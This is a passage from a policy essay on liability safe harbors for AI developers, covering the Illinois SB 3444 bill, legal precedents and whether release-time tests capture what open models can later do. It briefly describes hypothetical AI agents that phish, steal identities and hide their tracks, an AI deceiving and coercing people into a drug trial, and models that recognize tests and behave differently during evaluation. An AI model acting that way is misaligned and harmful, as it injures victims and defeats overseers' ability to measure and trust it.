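The effect on risk also depends on the harbor's conditions. Suppose the harbor requires only a document that costs $50,000 and prevents nothing. Almost any threat of liability would make the document worth writing, but the harbor would never lower the risk. If L were above one half, the risk would double from 0.5 to 1 percent. Weil and Arnold warned about this sort of light-touch exchange. If the harbor instead required both the test and the safeguard, it would never raise the risk in this example. But because the conditions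 would cost $2 million, developers would join only if L were above 0.2. Critics can also reply that real legislatures don't know which safeguard they have left off the list.

A milder harbor does less damage. Suppose meeting the conditions earns a presumption of due care that halves the developer's liability. A developer that started at L = 0.8 would still face L = 0.4, which is enough to make the unlisted safeguard worth buying.

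The example treats L as a fixed share, which fits strict liability better than negligence. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence would require developers to adopt only well-established safety practices. If the test is well established and the safeguard is new, a developer could skip the safeguard and still expect to win a negligence suit. Its risk would then be 0.8 percent with or without the harbor. So if Weil is right about negligence, a harbor takes away less than his comments with Arnold suggest, at least for novel precautions. Hand's tugboat decision is evidence against Weil's view of negligence, since Hand held the owner liable for lacking radios that hardly anyone in the trade supplied. But Weil expects courts to ask narrower questions of AI companies.

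### How strong liability is today

Nobody has measured L for AI developers. It is roughly the share of victims who can trace their injury to a particular model, times the share of those who win, times the share of the damages that the developer can pay. If those shares are 50, 50 and 80 percent, L is 0.2. Each could easily be lower, especially for open-weight models.

Even a victim who can trace the injury must usually identify something the developer should have done differently. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks so well that even a careful user would not prevent or notice the crime. To recover from the developer in Rhode Island, the victims would have to prove that a specific precaution would have prevented the theft, and no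 such precaution may have existed. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which accompanies a model bill, calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" because the important decisions happen inside a few laboratories. That is too strong as a general claim, because plaintiffs who know whom to sue and survive the early stages of a lawsuit can demand internal documents.

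Misuse by a third party is a further obstacle to liability, because courts often hesitate to make one party pay for another's crime. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told senators that existing law "will under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI". Weil nevertheless thinks that if Meta published a model's weights and terrorists used a modified version to build a bioweapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But he sees no prospect of holding Meta liable for the damage if Chinese laboratories learned from the model and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous product to stay ahead. An open release can therefore cause indirect harms that even a strong liability system would not cover.

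For some harms, no person may be culpable. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. The warehouse owner could more easily prove intent, because a human attacker clearly meant to break in, but that attacker has disappeared.

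Insolvency limits L even when the victim has a perfect case. Without insurance, a company worth $200 million that causes $1 billion in harm can pay at most a fifth of it, so L cannot exceed 0.2. A university group could pay far less. Weil notes that after the largest catastrophes, an award would bankrupt any developer, and the courts might no longer function.

Other evidence suggests that liability is stronger than this. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves. In the United States, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court ruled that the app could be considered a product and let a claim based on its design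 proceed. In both cases, the company ran the service itself and people used it directly. The company's identity was never in doubt, and the injury did not involve a crime by a third party.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the common law is flexible enough to handle AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which suggests he doesn't think flexibility is enough. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) observed that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot litigation, and in October 2026 Eastland still found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, nevertheless argue that existing liability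 law would work better than new rules.

L depends on what developers expect, so uncertainty affects it whatever the eventual verdicts are. The guest commentary *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to handle these cases consistently. That unpredictability may lead a cautious company to spend more on safety than its average legal bill would justify, while a reckless competitor may assume it will never lose a case.

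The evidence suggests that L differs greatly between kinds of harm. It may well exceed one third when a hosted chatbot injures its own user and the company holds the logs, and a harbor with a short list of conditions could remove important incentives there. When strangers misuse open-weight models, L is probably much lower and could be below 0.1. Few developers would then accept a harbor whose conditions were expensive to meet, and one whose conditions were cheap to meet would take away whatever compensation victims had left while doing little for safety.

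### What objectors want instead

If victims can hardly ever win, liability gives developers little incentive to take care. Critics who say victims hardly ever win can consistently object that a harbor would destroy an important incentive only if they are arguing for strengthening liability first, and many do want that.

Weil and Arnold favor the more modest alternative, which leaves liability law as it is and treats compliance only as evidence of care. They add that better transparency and evaluation would help companies divide the costs of liability among themselves by contract, though contracts cannot protect strangers such as the warehouse owner. This approach keeps all existing incentives, but it gives small developers no more certainty and does not raise L.

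A model bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on catastrophic risks, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The totals can come from a single event or from any 12-month period. The bill would apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of causing such harm. It would leave existing claims such as negligence in place.

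The bill would make developers of open-weight models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of a modified version, for five years after release. It would not help the owner of a single warehouse with $3 million of spoiled food. If attackers used the same model against 400 such warehouses within a year, the combined loss of $1.2 billion would appear to qualify as catastrophic harm. Copies of the model would still be in circulation after five years, but people harmed after that would have to rely on existing law.

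A companion product liability proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats the developer as the model's manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters it. A developer that publishes a model's weights would struggle to call the removal of its safeguards unforeseeable, because the practice is well known in the field.

Strict liability spares victims from proving carelessness, but a bankrupt company still could not pay them in full, and the model bill applies specifically to harms that could bankrupt a developer. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 in harm. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2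 billion, so Weil would let each participant collect another $20 million in punitive damages. A developer that anticipated such awards would have to take the larger danger into account. However, courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they have been reluctant to approve awards that far exceed the actual loss, as this one would at 200 times the loss. Weil also proposes mandatory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

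Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A certificate showing that a developer was careful would therefore be no defense, which conflicts with the basic idea of a harbor.

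Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, is narrower. It would make the developer pay when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, but only if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen the conduct. Under this rule, the phishing victims could recover from the developer, but the warehouse owner could not, because the attacker intended the break-in.

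A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy comes closer to the warehouse case. It would impose civil and criminal liability on developers and operators of AI agents for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, according to Stanciuc. A court would still have to decide which limits were reasonable, and the developer would presumably offer its test results as evidence.

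If Congress or the states adopted broad strict liability, L would rise, and developers would be willing to pay more for protection. In the worked example, a developer at L = 0.25 would accept conditions costing up to $2.5 million to escape its expected liability. At L = 1, it would accept conditions costing up to $7 million, because without the harbor it would spend $2 million on precautions and expect to pay $5 million in damages. Stronger liability would therefore make a harbor with few conditions more damaging, but it would also let legislators insist on more of them.

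## Whether testing and disclosure conditions turn into box-checking

How much a harbor reduces risk depends on whether its conditions change what developers do. Box-checking means meeting a condition without reducing the risk it is meant to address. Suppose the harbor in the warehouse example requires "a test for hacking ability", and the developer gives its model fifty multiple-choice questions about network protocols. The developer has met the condition but learned almost nothing about whether the model can break into a control system.

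In the earlier worked example, the required test was useful. A test done only to check a box prevents no harm, so the harbor has the same effect as one that requires only a $50,000 document.

### An Illinois bill, clause by clause

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced as Senate Bill 3444, is a good test of the claim because its conditions consist almost entirely of testing and disclosure. A developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The bill defines frontier models as those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train.

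A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill leaves ordinary lawsuits alone, so the warehouse owner could still sue over the $3 million of spoiled food. The owners of 400 warehouses who lost $1.2 billion between them could probably sue too, as long as a human directed the attacks. But if an AI agent broke into all 400 on its own, the developer would be protected.

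The protocol has to contain a "high-level summary" of seven subjects.

| Subject | What the developer must describe | What the wording leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Its procedures for assessing foreseeable critical harms | Which tests to run, and how hard to push the model |
| Thresholds | How it decides that a model has become dangerous, with an illustrative summary of actions it may take | Where to set the threshold, and whether to act |
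| Safeguards | Its safeguards and how it judges their effectiveness | How effective they need to be |
| Outside assessment | Whether and how it uses third parties | Whether to use any |
| Security | Its cybersecurity practices, including protection of unreleased weights | The level of security |
| Monitoring | How it will watch for and respond to harm, if it deploys the model itself | Nearly everything, if it only publishes the weights |
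| New risks | How it decides that a model needs further assessment | When a model needs it |

The transparency report has to identify the model, summarize the test results and describe the steps taken in response. No test result prevents a release. In both documents, the developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect model security, trade secrets and proprietary information. It doesn't have to justify a redaction, though it would under the RISE Act, and it doesn't have to show anyone the full text.

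Suppose a company's protocol states that the company "may apply additional safeguards" if a model can give a novice substantial help with a chemical weapon. Tests show that the model can. The company holds a meeting, decides that its existing filters are good enough, publishes a paragraph about having assessed chemical risks, and releases the model. It has met both document requirements. If an attacker later uses the model's help to kill 150 people, the victims' families can win only by proving that the company was reckless.

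The strongest condition is that the developer must have followed its protocol before release. If a company promised two weeks of outside testing in its protocol and allowed only three days, it would lose its protection, and the families could sue for ordinary negligence. But this gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The duty also ends at release, so a company that promised to monitor its model for misuse and stopped after a month would keep its protection unless stopping was reckless.

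### Ways around the documents

A developer can skip both documents for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in risk, from a model it has already evaluated. The word "reasonably" lets a court question the developer's judgment. If a developer evaluates model A and then releases model B under the exemption, it must compare model C with A, because it never evaluated B. Small improvements therefore could not accumulate unnoticed forever. But the exemption has a weakness, because developers often find out what a new model can do by testing it, and the exemption applies before any testing.

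A developer with a similar protocol also counts as compliant under the bill if it agrees to be bound by the European Union's requirements for general-purpose models, or if it signs an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The agreement must allow the agency to publish information about its evaluations of released models. Agency evaluation could produce better testing than the developer would do alone, since the agency would have its own experts. But the developer gets its protection by signing the agreement, whatever the agency finds. Under the European option, it gets protection by agreeing to be bound, and the bill does not address what happens if it then breaks the European rules.

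A developer can also qualify for immunity in Illinois by complying with another state's substantially similar framework. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. If a court found the California law similar enough, a developer that obeyed it would get immunity without doing anything new. Illinois residents would lose their right to sue over the worst disasters and get nothing in exchange, which is a more serious defect than a vague protocol.

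The exception for intentional and reckless harm is a real limit on the bill, but it exposes a company that tested honestly more than one that barely tested. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that a company's state of mind typically does not matter in cases about highly dangerous activities, and that intent will be very hard to prove where AI is involved (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Recklessness, which generally means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk, is easier to prove. In the chemical weapons example, the company's own test results would be strong evidence of it. A company that had asked its model only some easy questions would have left no such evidence. Some courts treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, but the families would first have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

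### OpenAI's support and retreat

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat and a leader of the Illinois Senate, filed the bill on February 4, 2026. Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground*, published in March, described it as very similar to an idea floated by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. The clause on substitutes also had a precursor in Lehane's August 2025 letter to California's governor, under the heading *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

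OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill, and in April a company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they focus on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill and was backing a rival one in Illinois. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that transparency legislation should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

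In a February poll commissioned by two AI safety groups, nine in ten of the Illinois Democrats and independents surveyed also opposed exempting AI companies from legal liability. The question probably did not describe the bill's conditions, and the groups were not neutral, but a margin that large is hard to attribute to wording alone. By mid-April, Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reports, citing Politico.

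In May OpenAI either changed or clarified its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help harmonize state and national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the harbor as an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept in full, because the harbor was the bill's central provision, OpenAI had testified for the bill, and Cunningham had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026), shows that the Senate last acted on May 22, when it sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of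 AI models*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits and which Governor JB Pritzker later signed.

OpenAI repeated its new position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation published on June 2. It recommends that liability frameworks "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower harbor. Khan (2026), in *DEMOCRATIC GOVERNANCE OF FRONTIER AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the phrase "a stance rather than a standard" because OpenAI does not specify whether following the framework would give developers a safe harbor or only count as evidence of due care.

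The episode is weak evidence that harbors become blanket shields in practice, because the bill stalled and its harbor had so little support that its main corporate backer disowned it. It does show that a harbor with very light conditions can attract a senior sponsor and testimony from a large company. Older laws provide the best evidence on whether developers would have treated the conditions as boxes to check.

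### Antidiscrimination policies and judges

American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 by creating antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, though the law did not require any particular structure of this kind. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied how judges treated these structures in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned the structures, considered them relevant, and deferred to them. A judge deferred by inferring from the structures that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether they worked.

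Judges deferred more over the period. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive. Edelman and colleagues argue that companies were the first to regard the structures as signs of compliance, and that lawyers and judges later did the same.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same data in a companion article, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, to examine who won. After accounting for the judge's ideology in a statistical model, they found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the structures without scrutinizing them. The effect was strongest among liberal judges, who were otherwise more favorable to plaintiffs. Krieger and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that many of the structures were ineffective.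 Some companies, for example, created equal opportunity offices with no authority to change anything.

These figures are limited because nobody assigned the policies to employers at random, and a judge who already thinks the employer is innocent may mention its grievance procedure as an extra reason. The sample also includes only written opinions, so it leaves out cases that settled. But the pattern over 35 years is what one would expect if judges gradually came to check for formal compliance instead of answering the question they were supposed to answer.

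An AI developer's care, like an employer's motive, is hard to observe from outside. A judge who cannot tell whether a hacking test was any good may instead rely on the fact that the company has a testing policy, a safety committee and a forty-page report. This is a problem for both harbors and the alternative that Weil and Arnold prefer, in which compliance is only evidence of care. Most judges in the sample had no harbor to apply, and they gradually came to defer under ordinary law, even though the plaintiff was free to argue that the policies were a sham. A harbor would go further by requiring every judge to defer from the start, including those who would have looked more closely.

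### Cybersecurity in Ohio

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is one of the closest existing models for an AI harbor. It gives a business an affirmative defense against tort claims that it failed to prevent a data breach through reasonable security. The business must prove that it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The program's required scope depends on the business's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

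The Ohio law avoids several weaknesses of the Illinois bill. A business must comply with its program as well as publish or possess it, and that duty is not limited to the period before a product launch. Outsiders write the frameworks, and when they revise one, the business has one year to conform to the new version. Under a condition like this, the warehouse developer could not have relied in November on testing methods that experts had abandoned two years earlier.

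But "reasonably conforms" is a flexible phrase, and most of the frameworks list risk-management practices but leave many choices to the organization. A court would have to decide whether a business had chosen sensibly, which is much of what it would decide in a negligence trial anyway. Few published decisions apply the defense. The law is therefore useful as an example of drafting, but it provides almost no evidence about whether companies with the defense suffer fewer breaches.

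### Children's privacy programs

The record on children's privacy is longer and less encouraging. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), websites and apps for children generally need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can approve private programs that certify companies' compliance, and a company that follows an approved program's guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule. This protects the company from government enforcement, not from suits by parents, who have no right to sue under the act.

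TRUSTe, which ran one of the approved programs and also sold other privacy seals, was supposed to recheck its clients every year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and early 2013. The company paid $200,000 to settle. In 2017 it paid New York another $100,000 over inadequate checks for tracking technology on popular children's sites. In 2021 another program, run by Aristotle International, left the list of approved programs after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough.

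In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, Reyes, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018) built a system that ran Android apps automatically and recorded what personal data left the phone and where it went. Of 5,855 popular free children's apps, a majority were potentially violating COPPA, mostly through other companies' advertising and analytics code. About 19 percent collected identifying information through code whose terms of service prohibited its use in children's apps. The sample included more than 200 apps certified by an approved program, and Reyes and colleagues found little sign that these behaved any better than the rest.

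The word "potentially" matters because an automated test cannot settle whether a company broke the law. Still, certification should have made a visible difference if it was working. COPPA's consent requirement is fairly specific, much more so than anything in the Illinois protocol, but the checking failed. Many of these companies may have been certified as meeting the condition without meeting it at all, which is not box-checking in the strict sense but has the same result for a parent or a warehouse owner.

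### The internet provider that lost its protection

A condition on a liability harbor had force in one copyright case. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects internet providers from damages over their subscribers' piracy only if they have adopted and "reasonably implemented" a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. In 2014, the music company BMG sued the provider Cox Communications over songs that Cox's subscribers had shared.

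Cox's policy was to send warnings as complaints about a subscriber accumulated, then suspend the account, and consider termination after thirteen complaints. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), a federal appeals court looked at what Cox did in practice. For years, employees had terminated repeat infringers and then quickly reactivated them, with a manager's encouragement. When Cox stopped reactivating people in 2012, terminations fell from about fifteen a month to less than one. Cox had also been automatically deleting every complaint from BMG's agent. The court held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and could not use the harbor. The jury had awarded BMG $25 million, but the court ordered a new trial because of an error in the jury instructions, and the parties settled.

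The Illinois bill lacks several features of that condition. The words "reasonably implemented" allowed the court to examine what Cox did as well as what its policy said. Terminations are easy to count, so Cox could not present a warning email as one. Cox also had to keep its policy in operation for as long as it wanted protection, whereas the Illinois duty to follow the protocol would end on release day. BMG had money at stake and could demand Cox's internal emails, which no reader of a published policy could have done. The Illinois condition on adherence would allow the same kind of inquiry, but only into whether the developer kept the promises it had chosen to make during the months before release.

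One case doesn't show how many other providers had equally empty policies but never faced a plaintiff as determined as BMG. The condition also mattered only because Cox would otherwise have owed damages. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox in a separate suit by Sony, holding that a provider is not liable for its subscribers' infringement merely because it keeps serving people it knows are infringing. Providers now have much less reason to satisfy the harbor's condition, because they face much less liability without it. In the worked example's terms, liability strength (L) fell. AI developers would likewise have less reason to meet a harbor's conditions, however well drafted, if courts generally declined to hold them responsible for misuse by strangers.

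### How AI developers treat their own commitments

AI companies have made public safety commitments since 2023, mostly without any promise of legal protection. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the Biden administration, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average for securing model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

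A zero means the company disclosed nothing that earned credit. It may have excellent security and prefer not to describe it, so the study measures evidence of compliance better than compliance itself. But a court or a customer would be in the same position as the researchers. The Illinois bill would require developers to publish a summary of their security practices, which might have raised some of those zeros without making model weights any harder to steal.

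*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power, testing and the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to the harder questions and new companies added in the 2025 edition. Companies were most secretive about their training data, computing power and how people use their models after release. The Illinois protocol and report would not require them to disclose training data or usage figures.

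These scores support one argument for harbors. Voluntary disclosure has not made developers transparent, and IBM's score shows that much fuller disclosure is commercially possible, so a harbor with detailed requirements could produce information the public does not have. The scores give no reason to expect much from a harbor that lets each developer decide how much detail to disclose.

Two releases from 2025 show how the weak points in the Illinois bill might matter in practice. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual report on a model's safety testing, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may have been correct, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time. But the Illinois exemption for models without material differences would leave that kind of judgment to the developer, at least initially. In March, Google released an experimental version of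 Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its model card about three weeks later. The Illinois condition would have had some force here, because the transparency report must be online at release, but Google could have argued that an experimental version was not yet a release.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's transparency law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its published framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Such an ambiguity would matter more if a harbor depended on following the protocol, because a court that accepted the developer's reading would dismiss the victims' case. Judges sometimes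 interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to safety protocols. Developers would then have a reason to write their protocols clearly, or at least would not gain from vagueness.

### Conditions that depend on results

Supporters of harbors can accept most of this evidence and reply that the problem is badly written conditions. If a condition is specific and depends on a result, a developer cannot satisfy it with paperwork. For example, the fifty multiple-choice questions could satisfy a condition that asks only for "a test for hacking ability". A statute could instead protect the developer only if an independent team, given two weeks, $50,000 and permission to fine-tune the model, cannot get it to complete more than 5 percent of a secret set of break-in tasks.

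The employment research partly supports the reply. Krieger and colleagues report, citing a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, that structures holding employers accountable for tangible goals increased the number of women and minority managers. Their example is agreements with the federal government that contained goals and timetables for hiring or promotion. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little and may even have harmed minority groups. Cox's policy also failed on a measurable result, the number of terminations each month. However, the children's privacy record suggests that a specific rule does little when the people responsible for checking compliance don't check.

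Even a measured and checked result can mislead. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory because the company had installed software that recognized the test. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen was cheating, but a developer could get a similar result more innocently by training its model to refuse the sorts of requests evaluators are known to make. Keeping the test tasks secret reduces this danger but makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality.

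The larger difficulty for AI is that legislators may not yet know what result to write into the statute. Khan points out that even hacking and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and that OpenAI's federal proposal never defines the "severe risk" on which several of its duties depend. In 2022 Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. If legislators put a number in a harbor anyway, they may choose one that is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger.

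Khan's suggestions for disclosure are more modest and could be adopted sooner. The law would specify what a report must contain and how often the developer must file it. The developer would give a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy, and someone other than the developer would settle disputes about what the public version may omit. These rules would have exposed the vague paragraph in the chemical weapons example, since the regulator could have compared it with the test results. They would not have stopped the release, and the company would have kept its immunity unless the harbor also treated a misleading report as a failure to meet the condition.

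The employment evidence is also less reassuring when applied to hacking. When a company keeps a promise to promote more women, the number it reports is the outcome the law was meant to produce, but a developer's score on a set of break-in tasks is only a prediction about harm that has not happened yet, made with the methods available on the day of the test.

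## Whether tests at release reveal what an open model can later do

In the warehouse example, the developer tested its model for hacking ability in March, and the attacker used the model in November. Apart from the missing safeguards, the weights were the same. But a test measures the weights together with the instructions, tools and software that the testers supply, and by November other people had spent eight months improving those. A developer can therefore test honestly, publish everything and still report a score far below what its model will eventually achieve. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may realize a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release and misuse.

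### How a fixed set of weights can do more

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training. These include teaching the model to use tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, generating many answers and picking the best one, and training the model further on well-chosen data, which can improve particular skills. Another technique is scaffolding, which is software that splits a job into steps and passes information between copies of the model.

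To compare these techniques, Davidson and colleagues estimated a "compute-equivalent gain" for each. This is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve the model as much as the technique does. A gain of 5, for example, means the technique helped as much as using five times the training computation. The table gives one example of each kind of technique.

| Technique | What someone adds | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
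|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on questions about facts, math and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | An instruction to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | Software that lets the model try out and revise its own code | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
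| Choosing among answers | A specially trained copy that rates 100 attempts and submits the best | More than 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Better data | Training on detailed explanations written by a larger model | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

The low one-time costs matter most for open models. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at around $50 million. Further training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training cost, or under $500,000 for a model of that size, and the cheapest examples cost less than 0.01 percent, or $5,000. Although these figures leave out labor, they mean that far more people can improve a published model than could have built it.

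Some improvements depend on things that don't exist on release day. Training on a larger model's explanations requires a better model, so it cannot improve the most capable models of the moment, as Davidson and colleagues note. A year later, stronger models will be available, and a model that was once the best can be trained on their explanations. An open model can also work alongside other systems, each doing the part it does best. Testing the model by itself doesn't measure what the combination can do.

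The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other papers rather than running experiments, and a large gain on math problems may not carry over to other tasks. Developers have also started to apply many of these techniques before release. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, could already reason at length and use a browser. Outsiders should therefore have less to add than they did in 2023, but more recent results show that a model's achievable performance can still be far above its tested performance.

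### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent in its November 2026 results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model reached that score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and scored 70.3 percent with the standard one. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5 percent with an adapted setup and 49.8 percent with the standard one.

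The difference is mostly in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September post about an earlier version, explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 percent with the adapted one, at about $19,000. The adapted setup cost less because a model that remembers its earlier reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

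OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official setup at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model scored 13.3 percent on the public games with that setup, and 38.3 percent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the leaderboard suggested, but ARC Prize's later results with newer models support the explanation.

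Nobody retrained these models between the two scores, and OpenAI already used the better settings in its own products. ARC Prize reasonably used a plain setup to compare different companies' models on equal terms. But a harbor needs a test that estimates the most a determined user could get a model to do. A statute that simply named a public benchmark might adopt a setup that its designers never meant for that purpose.

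The setup also matters when a court or certifier compares two results. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, even though the scores came from different setups. A jury could easily make the same mistake with two hacking scores. Jurors would need to know which tools the testers used, how many attempts they allowed and what the model could remember, so a harbor that requires developers to publish results should require these details too.

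These results concern puzzle games and models that companies run themselves, so they don't show how much hacking ability a typical test misses. But anyone can write software around an open model, including people who would never tell the developer how well it worked. Some models also recognize tests and behave differently during them, which can make a score misleading even when the test is set up well.

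### Absent and unelicited abilities

Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. An ability is unelicited if the model had it at release but the tests failed to bring it out. It is absent if the model lacked it at release and gained it only because someone later added something, such as new training data.

An edit that raises an open model's test score can uncover an ability the model already had. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 percent of the weights in a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model's score on 500 competition math problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Before the edit, the model had got stuck repeating itself on 93 percent of the problems until it ran out of room. An independent rerun found that the unedited model scored between 44 and 52 percent with its long-form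 thinking mode off, which is the default setting, so the edit had mostly fixed a fault that hid the model's existing ability.

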